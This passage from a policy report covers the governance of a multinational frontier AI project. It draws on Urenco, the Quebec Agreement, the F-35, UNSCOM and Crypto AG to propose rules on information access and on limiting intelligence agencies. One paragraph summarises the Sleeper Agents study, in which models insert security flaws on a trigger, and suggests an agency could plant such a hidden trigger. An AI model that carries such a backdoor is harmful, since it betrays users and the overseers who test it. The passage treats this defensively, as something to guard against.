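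Expulsion needs a separate procedure, with stated grounds such as copying weights, shutting out inspectors or failing to pay. CERN's treaty allows two-thirds of all members to remove one that fails to meet its obligations. If votes are weighted, the accused sponsor should not vote, because A could otherwise use its 40 percent to block its own expulsion. The council should be able to suspend a sponsor's access the same day and take a few months to make the final decision, much as CERN did with Russia.

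The accused sponsor will probably dispute the charge. Under ITER's treaty, mediation can take 90 days, which is as long as a large training run, and arbitration follows only if both sides agree. An AI treaty should make arbitration compulsory and keep the suspension in force until the arbitrator rules. If the accused sponsor is also the host, the others should move their staff out and erase the weights at that site before they announce the vote.

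## Deciding what each sponsor may see

The founders of a shared project can limit what a departing sponsor takes away by showing every sponsor less from the start. But this would weaken oversight, because delegates need information to vote on test results, auditors need it to follow the spending, and key-holders need it to decide whether to unlock a model. For each kind of information, the founders have to work out who needs it for these tasks and how much harm a leak would do.

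### Six kinds of information

| Information | Who needs it to oversee the project | Harm if it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Testers, who have to run the model | Permanent, because the thief has the model |
| Training methods | Testers and the panel that reviews the safety case | A competitor saves months of work |
| Test results on dangerous abilities | Every delegate who votes at a safety gate | Small for the scores, possibly severe for the model's answers |
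| Unrepaired security flaws | The engineers who repair them, and someone to check on the engineers | Severe until the repair, usually small afterwards |
| Incidents | Every sponsor, within hours | Mostly embarrassment, unless the report reveals a flaw |
| Accounts | Every sponsor, its auditors and its parliament | Small, though suppliers could learn what the project pays others |

The weights are the most valuable item, but also the easiest to withhold from delegates. Overseers learn about a model by having experts run it and examine its inner workings, which the experts can do on the project's own computers.

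Training methods are harder to protect, because a useful one may fit on a single page and a delegate who has read it can't forget it. Abecassis and colleagues note that frontier developers rely mainly on trade secrets, not patents. A partner who learns a trade secret can often use it without anyone noticing, whereas using a patented invention requires a licence.

Test results are easier to share than they look because the project can release some parts and withhold others. A delegate voting on a model that might help someone make a biological weapon needs the score, the threshold, the number of attempts and the testers' opinion of how far to trust the result, but not the model's instructions for growing a pathogen.

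Details of a security flaw become less sensitive with time. The project could immediately tell every sponsor that a flaw exists, how serious it is and the deadline for repairing it. The technical details could follow after the repair, or after 90 days if the repair is late. Without the 90-day limit, managers could keep the details secret by never repairing the flaw.

### Four legal barriers

A sponsor's own laws may forbid it to share information, even if it wants to. Every government decides for itself which information would harm its security if disclosed, and classifies that information so that only people it has vetted may see it. Other countries normally accept its vetting only under an agreement to protect each other's secrets. Five sponsors would need ten such agreements, one for each pair, or a single agreement that covered them all.

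EFAI's founders can build on a common agreement that EU states signed in 2011. But under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, no member state has to supply information if it believes that doing so would harm its essential security interests. If one founder's intelligence service discovered that an EFAI model could shut down power stations, its government could lawfully keep this from the other six.

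Originator control is the rule that whoever supplied a secret decides who else may see it. Governments insist on this rule, and would probably share much less without it. But it can also keep information from the people who are supposed to check how officials use that information. In 2014 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, asked to inspect a report on how Europol, the EU's police agency, handled an agreement with the United States on bank data. Europol's own supervisory body had written the report, but Europol needed American consent to show it. The United States refused, and the Ombudsman closed the case without reading the report.

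The problem grows when a report combines several countries' secrets. If a safety report draws on material from four sponsors, and each would independently agree to wider circulation 80 percent of the time, all four would agree only 41 percent of the time. The founders can avoid most of this problem by consenting in advance. Any sponsor that supplies material for a safety case would let every cleared delegate read it. If the material would expose a spy or a method of interception, the sponsor would have a few days to write a version that leaves out those details.

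Export controls cover goods, software and technical knowledge with military uses, even if they aren't classified. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen counts as an export to that person's country, even inside the United States. An American chipmaker might therefore need a licence to explain a security feature to a Polish inspector. Most controlled technology can move between EU states without a licence.

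In January 2025 the US government extended its export controls to the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including some that foreigners trained abroad on American-designed chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule before companies had to comply. A future government could introduce a similar rule, and a model trained with all of EFAI's computing for a year would exceed that threshold. Before buying chips, the sponsors should get long-term permission from the chips' home country.

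Companies also have secrets. EU law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so AMD could lose that protection if it gave chip designs to seven governments without safeguards. The Centre for Future Generations listed intellectual property and cross-border data flows among the practical problems EFAI's forerunner would have to manage. Abecassis and colleagues want the partners' agreement to protect what each partner brings and to set rules for sharing the secrets they develop together.

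The project's purchase contracts could require every supplier to let the joint testing team examine any feature that the safety case relies on. If a supplier refused, the project would have to write its safety case as if the feature didn't work.

### What earlier projects let their members see

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) is the most open of the precedents. Article II bars CERN from involvement in work for military requirements and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The council must also publish audited accounts. The ban on military work makes the duty to publish much easier to accept, because members don't expect the results to help anyone's army. A member may still withhold information if it considers sharing it contrary to its security interests.

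EFAI's founders promised open science in the Élysée announcement. They could also copy CERN's ban on military work, but it would reassure EFAI's members less than it reassures CERN's, because a general-purpose model may be good at breaking into military networks even if the lab that built it takes no orders from a defence ministry.

The space station partners share less. Under JAXA's *Article 19 Exchange of Data and Goods*, they normally share without restriction whatever data the others need to connect their equipment and keep it safe. A partner may mark other data as export-controlled, proprietary or classified. The marking can limit the data to station work and forbid the recipient from passing it on without the supplier's written permission, which is originator control in practice. Partners transfer classified data only if both sides agree, and the recipient must protect it at least as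 well as the supplier does. No partner has to transfer anything that its national laws forbid it to share.

An AI project should adopt the presumption that safety data is unrestricted, but it would be harder to apply than on a space station. Engineers can attach a laboratory to a station if they know the size of the bolts and the voltage, without learning how the supplier built the laboratory. The information needed to check an AI model can't be separated as cleanly from how the model was made. To judge whether it behaves well only when it recognises a test, reviewers may have to know how its developers trained it, which is what the developers most want to keep secret.

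The closest precedent is uranium enrichment, because the machines that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed at Almelo in 1970 to develop gas centrifuges together, and their company became Urenco. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971) set up a Joint Committee with one representative from each government. The committee decides unanimously on classification, security, and any transfer of information, licences or equipment outside the three countries, and it can give the company binding orders.

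The three governments needed security rules before they had agreed to cooperate. The Dutch government's *Interim Agreement on security procedures and classification* (1970) acknowledged that even exploring the idea might require them to exchange classified data. The interim rules took effect on the day they were signed, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, sixteen months before the main treaty. The founders of a shared AI project would need similar rules before they showed one another their best models.

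Under Almelo's rules, the governments can send a dispute to arbitration, but any of them can block this by objecting on security grounds. In an AI project, a sponsor that withheld test results could use such an objection to prevent any ruling on whether it had the right to withhold them. An AI treaty should close this gap, perhaps by having arbitrators with security clearances hear these cases in private.

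The treaty also failed to prevent a disastrous leak. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor, and in 1974 he helped translate secret German centrifuge documents. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 and used what he had learned in its nuclear weapons programme. German secrets had leaked through a Dutch company, so the common rules had not made the partners equally careful.

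The Joint Committee reviewed the rules in 1979, when the affair became widely known, and asked Urenco to report on how the partner countries were applying them. The committee's own working group on security objected that this was the group's job, according to a British file published in Nonproarchive's *Pages 165-171 from FCO 96/1077* (2023). Its objection was reasonable, because Urenco was one of the organisations that had to follow the rules, though the group may also have been protecting its own role.

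Later partners could use the centrifuges but had no right to learn how they worked. When the French company Areva wanted to enrich uranium with Urenco's process, France had to sign a further treaty with the three governments. It took effect in July 2006, and Laka, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear energy, has published the text. Areva's plant received its centrifuges as "black boxes", which its operators could run but not open. A sponsor that could use a model only over a network would have the same kind of access. That is enough for a customer, but an overseer also needs to know how the model works.

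### How Britain lost access to atomic secrets

Britain started serious work on an atomic bomb before the United States did, but the American project soon overtook the British one. By early 1943, American officials had cut back what they told the British. The US State Department's *List of papers* for that year's Washington conference shows Churchill asking in February for cooperation to resume. He wanted Britain to be able to build its own bomb after the war. The Americans wanted British scientists but did not want to pay for a British nuclear industry.

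In August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement*, whose text is on Atomic Archive. They agreed that neither country would use the atomic bomb against the other, use it against anyone else without the other's consent, or pass information to third parties unless both agreed. Britain consented to the bomb's use against Japan in July 1945.

The agreement set three levels of access, according to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Members of a joint policy committee and their immediate technical advisers could exchange everything. Scientists working on the same part of the research could exchange everything about that part. Information about designing and running large plants, which Britain would need most after the war, could be exchanged only under special arrangements approved by the committee.

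In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full military and commercial collaboration after Japan's defeat unless both countries chose to end it. After Roosevelt died the following April, the American officials responsible had no authenticated copy of the agreement, and the Secretary of War had to ask the British for a photocopy. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a new promise of "full and effective cooperation".

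Within months they were arguing about what this meant. Attlee, now the British prime minister, wanted help with plutonium reactors. He pointed out that Britain had given up its own projects during the war, and complained that the Americans cooperated readily on uranium ore, where they gained most, but not on what Britain needed. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. American officials also disliked the idea of plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack.

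The US Congress ended the argument in August 1946 with the Atomic Energy Act, which made it illegal to give other countries most of the information Britain wanted. Few of the legislators who voted for the act had heard of the Quebec Agreement, because it was still secret.

Britain still had the ore, because a temporary arrangement of July 1946 split new supplies equally. Stocks piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 the two countries and Canada made a new deal, in which Britain let the United States have most of the ore and gave up its right to be asked before the bomb was used. In return it got exchanges of information in nine technical areas, as far as national laws allowed. Arneson acknowledges that the United States shared less than Britain would have liked, and blames the 1946 Act.

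Britain built its own reactors and plants, and tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. By 1951 it had spent nearly £100 million, most of it without telling parliament. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in October 1957 persuaded President Eisenhower that the allies should pool their scientific work. In July 1958 Congress changed the law, and the American and British governments signed an agreement that restored cooperation on weapons. The new law allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own. Britain qualified because it had duplicated much of the American work, which took twelve years.

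A shared AI project is supposed to spare its sponsors such duplication. So before they hand over money or chips, they should publish a list of what each will see, instead of promising full cooperation, and change any national law that conflicts with the list. A promise to share "as far as national laws allow" would do very little to protect a sponsor, because another member's parliament could change those laws.

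### Britain and the F-35's software

Britain faced a similar problem sixty years later with the F-35 fighter. Britain was the only foreign partner in the programme's top tier, had put in about $2 billion, and had chosen the aircraft for its new carriers. It wanted to be able to maintain and upgrade its jets and add weapons without asking the United States each time. The Ministry of Defence called this "operational sovereignty" and said this sovereignty required access to sensitive technology, including software.

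American officials worried that secrets about the F-35's software and stealth could reach other countries through British companies. The Bush administration had supported a general exemption for Britain from some US arms export rules, but leading members of the House of Representatives blocked it. By late 2005 British ministers were unlikely to get the exemption, so they concentrated on the F-35 itself.

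In March 2006 the British procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told a Senate committee that Britain could not buy the jet without the technology it needed. In May President Bush and Prime Minister Blair announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain the jet independently. Officials spent the rest of the year working out the details, while a parliamentary committee urged the government to prepare an alternative. In December Drayson said he had received the assurances he needed, and he signed the agreement for the next stage.

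Britain seems to have got much of the practical independence it wanted, but not the source code, the human-readable form of the software. An American programme official said in 2009 that no partner would receive it. Instead, British and Australian staff prepare data for their own jets, such as descriptions of enemy radars, at a shared laboratory on an American air base in Florida. This compromise lets Britain use the aircraft, but Britain still depends on the United States to change the core software and to host some essential work.

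The threat to walk away helped because Britain had not yet committed to buying the jets. It was still risky for Britain, since the carriers were designed around this kind of aircraft. An AI sponsor would have less leverage if it asked for access only after its ministries depended on the model.

### Do more members mean more leaks?

Khan obtained German secrets through a Dutch firm, and Fuchs reached the Manhattan Project as a member of the British team. These cases give some support to limiting how many people have access, but both men were technical staff, not officials overseeing a project on behalf of a government. Denying access to sponsors' delegates would not have stopped either of them.

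Delegates, like resident inspectors, would add few people to a large workforce. Suppose 500 employees can read the project's training methods, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39.4 percent. Adding two delegates from each of five sponsors, each as likely to leak as an employee, would raise it to 40.0 percent. If only 100 employees had access, the chance would be below 11 percent, even with the ten delegates.

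This assumes that delegates are as trustworthy as staff, but a government may order its delegates to pass on secrets. If each delegate had a 2 percent chance of leaking, the total chance of a leak, with 500 employees, would be about 50 percent. The objection is therefore serious for training methods and the weights, but much weaker for incidents, accounts and test scores, which would be of little use to an outsider.

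Withholding information from some sponsors also creates a problem, because they would still have to vote. The suggested rule for releasing a model requires four of the five states to agree. If only A, B and C could see the test results, every release would need the vote of at least one state that had not seen them. D and E could not exercise oversight without the results. They could refuse everything, which would paralyse the project, or follow A's advice, which would give A their votes.

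A wider membership may even make the project more open. Abecassis and colleagues expect that a group of states with different interests would find it harder than a single state to keep a technology from everyone else. That is useful if the technology is a medical model but dangerous if it is a hacking tool, so the council still has to decide case by case.

### Rooms, delegates, summaries and tiers

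A viewing room lets people read documents without taking them away. Germany opened one in 2016 so that members of parliament could read the draft trade agreement between the EU and the United States. They had to leave their phones outside and could stay for two hours at a time, without their staff. Greenpeace published 248 pages of the draft three months later, so the room inconvenienced readers without keeping the text secret. Delegates to the AI project should have several days to read and be allowed to bring an expert with security clearance. They should also be able to ask the testers to run the model again, since the documents won't cover questions their writers didn't consider.

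Cleared delegates can see more than the public, but a clearance alone should not give them access to every file. Under NATO's 1964 agreement on atomic information, in the text published by the Dutch government, nobody is entitled to access solely because of rank, appointment or security clearance. The person must also need the information for their work. This is a good rule for an AI project if the project's treaty defines which work counts. Otherwise the director could decide that a delegate who criticizes the project has no need to know.

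If delegates may not tell their minister why a model worries them, the minister has to accept their advice on trust. Each sponsor's delegates should therefore be able to speak freely with at least one security-cleared minister, and preferably also with a small cleared committee in parliament.

A trusted third party can examine secrets that the sponsors don't see, then publish a summary. Britain tried this with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. From 2010, security-cleared staff at a centre that Huawei paid for inspected the company's source code, and a board led by a British intelligence official later began to publish annual findings. In 2018 the board said that it could give only limited assurance about the equipment's security, partly because the staff could not confirm that the code they had inspected was the code running in British networks.

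The arrangement worked in that the board was willing to publish an unwelcome answer. It also shows that testers of a shared project should first check that the model they are testing is the one people will use. But a summary is a poor substitute for evidence when experts disagree, so any sponsor should be able to send a cleared specialist to see the full material.

Tiers of membership are the usual way to limit sensitive work to a few members of a large project. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, proposes two tiers. Most research would be open or easy to share, with protection at level 1 or 2 on RAND's scale. Models that passed a danger threshold, and some defence-related work, would move to an upper tier at level 3 or 4. Governments would have to meet strict cybersecurity standards to gain access to the upper tier, and new members might also have to meet standards on the rule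 of law. A risk unit inside the upper tier would report dangers to the relevant national authorities.

Tiers give governments a reason to improve their security, and newcomers could join the lower one quickly. But a model would move to the higher tier only once it had proved dangerous, and by then the lower tier might already have published the methods behind it. The council should decide on the tier before each large training run, based on what the run is likely to produce. Tiers would also exclude a sponsor with weak security from the information it needs for the most important votes. They would work better if they determined where a sponsor reads something rather than whether it may read it.

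### An access table for the five sponsors

Suppose A hosts the main data centre, and A, B and C each have a secure reading room that meets the project's standard. D's room failed its last inspection. E has no such room and no AI specialist with a security clearance.

| Information | A, the host | B and C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One piece of the key, no copy | One piece of the key, no copy | One piece of the key, no copy | One piece of the key, no copy |
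| Training methods | Two delegates read them in the project's room | Two delegates read them in the project's room | Two delegates read them in the project's room | A specialist from the joint testing team, chosen by E, reads them and advises its delegates |
| Test results on dangerous abilities | Full report, in its own secure room | Full report, in their own secure rooms | Full report, in the project's room | Full report, in the project's room, with the specialist |
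| Unrepaired security flaws | Severity and deadline at once, details if its engineers must help with the repair | Severity and deadline at once, details for one of the two in turn | Severity and deadline at once, details after repair or 90 days | Severity and deadline at once, details after repair or 90 days |
| Incidents | Alert within two hours, full report within 72 | The same | The same | The same |
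| Accounts | Everything, with a published version | The same | The same | The same |

The full test report includes the scores, the conditions of the tests and the experts' opinions. The joint testing team withholds the model's most dangerous answers, but a delegate who doubts the team's account of them can ask for a second specialist to review them.

All five sponsors have the same evidence before they vote on a model, although D's and E's delegates have to travel to read it. The council should give them at least five working days to do so before it votes. Only A's engineers and one other sponsor, either B or C, learn how an unrepaired flaw works. A may have to know because the flaw is on its territory, and the other sponsor has to know because A might otherwise be tempted to use the flaw.

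D can read the test results at home once its room passes a new inspection. The joint team should have to offer that inspection within three months of D's request, so that A cannot keep D at a disadvantage by delaying the inspection.

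## Setting limits on intelligence agencies

Sponsors can agree on who may see what and still lose control if their intelligence agencies ignore the agreement. The project can't exclude the agencies, because it needs some of their help. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that stopping a determined state from stealing a model's weights may be impossible without government assistance. But agencies have their own interests in a frontier model, so the sponsors should decide separately on each of five roles the agencies could play.

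| Role | Why sponsors might want it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting staff | Agencies can check foreign contacts, debts and false identities | An agency keeps out people it dislikes, or recruits those whose secrets it learns |
| Defending the project against theft | Agencies know how hostile states break into networks | The defenders copy the weights themselves |
| Warning about rivals | Nobody else may know how close another country is to a dangerous model | The council can't check the warning and skips tests because of it |
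| Using the model | It could protect government networks and analyse intelligence | One sponsor hacks other countries with a tool that all of them paid for |
| Spying on other sponsors | It might reveal that a partner is cheating | Partners hide information or leave |

Vetting is necessary but catches few spies. British security officials had cleared the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs before he joined the Manhattan Project. Suppose two of 1,000 applicants are spies, and vetting stops half the spies but also rejects 4 percent of honest applicants. It would keep out one spy and about 40 honest people. If the host's agency did all the vetting, it could also reject two or three capable foreign critics, and nobody would notice the extra rejections among so many.

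Defending the project conflicts with using its model for hacking. An agency that finds a flaw in common software can report it for repair or keep it for breaking into other people's computers. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications for the United States, reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows to itself for about five years. Thieves obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and in 2017 other attackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. The project's sponsors would face the same choice every week if its model found flaws quickly.

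An agency that wants a stronger model also gains when the council believes a rival is ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse would give a government project its own division to track rivals' progress and prepare for crises such as a theft of the weights. That seems sensible, but someone also has to tell the council when a threat recedes. Many Manhattan Project scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was not close to building one, but Joseph Rotblat was almost the only scientist to leave.

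Spying on partners undermines the intelligence agencies' other four roles. Once partners suspect one agency's network defenders of espionage, they have reason to refuse its help even when they need it. The best argument for spying is that it may expose cheating that the official inspectors miss, but a shared project's logs and resident inspectors expose much of the cheating openly.

### UNSCOM in Iraq

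The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had no spies or satellites and depended on governments for tips. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) attributed the inspectors' successes to intelligence such as satellite photographs and defectors' reports, and warned that the inspectors were running out of leads.

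Iraq often learned where inspectors were going and moved the evidence before they arrived. UNSCOM therefore wanted to listen to the Iraqi units responsible. According to a press account reproduced by Global Policy Forum, the eavesdropping began in February 1996, with equipment that included commercial scanners.

In January 1999 the US government confirmed that it had installed interception equipment in Iraq at UNSCOM's request. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the Americans gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest, including information about Saddam Hussein's personal security. US officials blamed Iraq for the overlap, since the same units guarded both the weapons and the president. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that officials called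 the intelligence a by-product of inspection and denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam. Newspapers reported that the material had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes of December 1998. Butler denied that UNSCOM had facilitated spying.

A more serious allegation followed in March. The *Washington Post*, citing unnamed officials, reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. The antennas supposedly picked up Iraqi military communications that had nothing to do with banned weapons. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, notes that Butler, his predecessor Rolf Ekeus and the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, all denied knowing of such an operation. A White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether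 it had kept UNSCOM in the dark, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

Iraq had stopped the inspections months before the scandal, and the inspectors had left just before the air strikes, but the scandal made it much harder to send UNSCOM back. A UN panel drawn mostly from UNSCOM and the IAEA recommended using UN employees instead of experts on loan wherever possible. In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body whose inspectors were UN staff.

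Even if the hidden antennas never existed, the confirmed part of the story shows a risk for a shared project. UNSCOM had a good reason to ask for help, but it let one government sort the intercepts and choose which to hand over. If a sponsor's agency monitors the project's network for intruders, the project should hold the complete recordings, and specialists from a second sponsor should help install the equipment.

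### Crypto AG

In 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold governments machines for encrypting their messages. The company sold some customers machines whose encryption the two agencies could break. The Germans withdrew in 1993, but the Americans kept the company. Swissinfo's *Investigation opened into Swiss encryption firm linked to CIA* reports that the operation targeted more than 100 countries and allegedly continued until at least 2018.

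Journalists exposed the operation in February 2020, using a leaked internal CIA history. The United States has declined to comment, but Bernd Schmidbauer, a former German minister responsible for the intelligence services, confirmed the operation in full, according to Swissinfo. A Swiss parliamentary committee concluded that the CIA history was authentic, despite small mistakes about Switzerland. The best English account of the committee's findings is *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates the committee's summary.

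The committee found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known about the ownership since 1993. The service collected details of the weakened machines so that it could read other countries' messages too, and later did so with American consent. This was legal, but the committee thought it wrong that successive defence ministers had not been told. Within the service, only its heads and at most two other employees knew.

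Knowledge of a deliberate weakness also tends to spread beyond the agencies that created it. From 1976 the Danish, Dutch, French, German and Swedish agencies cooperated in an alliance called Maximator and exchanged the methods used in Crypto AG's weakened machines. Three of those five countries are now founders of EFAI.

Crypto AG apparently never sold a weak machine to the Swiss government, which could inspect the machines and influence their design. Inspection also helped Swiss officials discover in the 2000s that a different Swiss company had sold them insecure equipment, and they took steps to fix the problem. Customers without such access had to trust the brand and Switzerland's neutrality.

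A host state could treat its partners the same way by serving them a slightly worse model. Suppose that 5 percent of the programs a model writes for most users contain a security flaw, but 10 percent of those it writes for sponsor E do. Testers would need about 435 programs from each group to have an 80 percent chance of noticing the difference. If the rate for E were only 6 percent, they would need more than 8,000 from each group. Inspectors could check more quickly by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights on the machines serving each sponsor. Matching fingerprints would show that everyone is using the same weights, but inspectors would also have to compare the hidden instructions that operators can add to a user's request.

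Matching fingerprints can't rule out a hidden behaviour in the common model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. An agency could choose a trigger that testers would never think to try, such as the name of one ministry's internal software. It is safer to control who can alter the training data and to let inspectors from several sponsors examine it, as the Swiss could examine their cipher machines during design.

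### What national watchdogs can't see

Most democracies have a committee or commission that checks whether their intelligence agencies obey the law, but its authority covers only its own country's agencies. Five sponsoring countries can form ten pairs whose agencies exchange information. Each oversight body can see only its own country's side of the four exchanges that country takes part in, so none can see both sides of any exchange.

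Suppose country A's law forbids its intelligence agency to use the shared model to analyse its own citizens' messages, so the agency asks country B's agency to do it. B's watchdog sees a lawful request from an ally about foreigners, while A's watchdog sees only a finished report from abroad. A's watchdog may not see even that report, because originator control lets B restrict who has access to it.

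The Belgian, Danish, Dutch, Norwegian and Swiss intelligence watchdogs each investigated how their own country's agencies exchanged data on foreign terrorist fighters, and they met to compare methods. In the EOS Committee's *Strengthening oversight of international data exchange between intelligence and security services* (2018), they report that none of them had an explicit legal basis for exchanging data with another watchdog. They could not discuss agreements between their agencies, even ones that all five had read. Some facts were public in one country and confidential in another.

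They proposed that watchdogs should at least be free to discuss these agreements with each other, and perhaps also any information the agencies had already exchanged. This is a modest request, since the agencies would already have shared that information across borders. But it would not have helped in the Crypto AG case, because the Swiss watchdog did not know what to ask about. The Swiss Parliament (2020) records that officials briefed its oversight committee specifically on cryptology in 2007 and 2009 without mentioning the company.

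Progress since then seems to have been mostly in working methods. Britain's watchdog welcomed the statement within weeks and promised to share its experience (IPCO's *Strengthening oversight* (2018)). It later joined the group. But in March 2019 the UN's special rapporteur on privacy, Joseph Cannataci, said some countries' laws still effectively prevented watchdogs from consulting one another, according to Scoop's *States must bridge privacy gap in intelligence sharing* (2019).

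EFAI would have the same problem, because only one of its seven founding countries, the Netherlands, had a watchdog among the five. EU institutions could not easily provide the missing oversight, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and the AI Act exempts systems used only for that purpose. The Commission would probably have no power to ask how a founding country's intelligence agency used an EFAI model.

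### Where governments now put AI work

The United States has given its intelligence agencies a large part in overseeing AI. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the NSA's director uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this system as a basis for compulsory licensing.

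The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart to the UK's AI institute, is part of the Commerce Department. It already had voluntary agreements to test companies' models before release, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects the new assessments to build on its work. CAISI's results may therefore inform an intelligence agency's decision.

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum that combined two of the roles in the table. In it, he told the NSA and other agencies to help companies secure their data centres, and told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

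In practice the NSA may have more influence than the order suggests. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the agency sometimes slows unreleased models, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, and that the arrangement is in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei doesn't name the models or the sources, so outsiders can't tell whether these decisions were good. With such secrecy in a shared project, the other sponsors couldn't tell a delay for safety from one that gave the host's agency a head start.

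VandeHei also describes a case in which the NSA seems to have behaved well. From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help to break encryption. As a codebreaking agency, the NSA had an obvious reason to keep quiet and exploit this progress. Instead, the administration asked the companies to pause the work, and in December the NSA publicly urged organisations to upgrade their encryption, sooner than the companies had expected. But the progress had been kept secret for months, and the sponsors of a shared project would need to hear such news at the beginning, because their own governments' messages would be at risk.

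The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it, with no outside check. It recommends that federally funded research centres review the assessments. These centres don't depend on AI companies for money, but they already work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be better at catching technical errors than at resisting pressure from the agency.

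In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force. Clayton oversees all the US intelligence agencies. The other members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*, 2026). Gold (2026) reports in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the task force is concentrating on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. If the United States led a shared project like the one Forethought proposes, the official coordinating its AI policy would also oversee the agencies most interested in using the model and in watching the partners.

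Britain keeps more distance between the two by placing its AI Security Institute in the science ministry. Ministers told Parliament that the institute would work with the national security community, including the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The institute lists Adam Beaumont, previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, as its interim director, but by the end of November 2026 it had new directors, who signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

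The British arrangement is a better model for a shared project, because the testers can use an agency's knowledge without taking orders from it. But if the project borrows testers from the institute, the other sponsors should know which testers came from GCHQ and whether they still have duties to it.

### A set of rules

The five sponsors in the example could adopt these rules in their founding agreement:

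1. Each sponsor declares up to three liaison officers. Its agencies contact the project only through them, except for vetting interviews.
2. The project records every agency request in a register within 24 hours, including requests for information, computing time or changes to a model. Cleared delegates from all five sponsors can read it. An entry may leave out the reason for a request if it would expose a source, but not who asked, what they wanted or what they received.
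3. No agency may secretly give instructions to anyone who works for the project, including its own citizens and staff on loan. Anyone who receives such an approach tells the joint inspector within two days.
4. Each sponsor vets its own citizens to a common standard. If another sponsor objects to a candidate, a panel from three other states hears the reasons and decides. Agencies may not use vetting files to recruit sources.
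5. Agencies that defend the project work in mixed teams. They may not take away weights, user requests or network recordings, and they report every flaw they find to the project.
6. Warnings about rivals go to all five sponsors in writing, with a statement of how confident the agency is. A second sponsor's agency comments on each one before the council relies on it.
7. No agency may use the model for intelligence work without the support of two-thirds of the votes and four of the five states. No vote can permit its use against another sponsor.
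8. A joint inspector with clearance from every sponsor may read all the material covered by these rules. The inspector reports breaches to the council and to all five national watchdogs on the same day.

A complete ban on intelligence use would be easier to police than the seventh rule, because any agency account on the system would be a breach. It would suit a civilian research lab such as EFAI, unless the lab published its weights, since any agency could then download them. For a frontier project, a vote is probably more realistic. A sponsor that pays 40 percent of the cost is unlikely to let its agencies fall behind those of countries outside the project, and if it agreed to a ban it never meant to keep, the work would just continue in secret.

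The third rule may conflict with national law. British ministers, for example, can secretly order communications companies to help with interception, and reportedly gave Apple such an order in early 2025. Each sponsor should exempt the project from these powers in its own legislation before the agreement takes effect, because staff can't be expected to break their own country's law to comply with an international agreement.

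The joint inspector closes the gap between the watchdogs, but any sponsor could block an appointment by refusing clearance. If each of the five sponsors had a 90 percent chance of clearing a candidate, the chance that all five would do so is only 59 percent. With three candidates, the chance that all five would clear at least one rises to 93 percent. The sponsors should therefore nominate three candidates at once, and agree to let the whole project pause new agency requests while the post is empty. All five should also keep copies of the register in case one is destroyed. Between 2011 and 2014, Switzerland's intelligence service destroyed correspondence with foreign agencies that its own rules required it to keep.

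### Which breaches would show

| Breach | What might reveal it | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| An agency uses the model without permission | Accounts that don't match the register | Good, if every account belongs to a named person |
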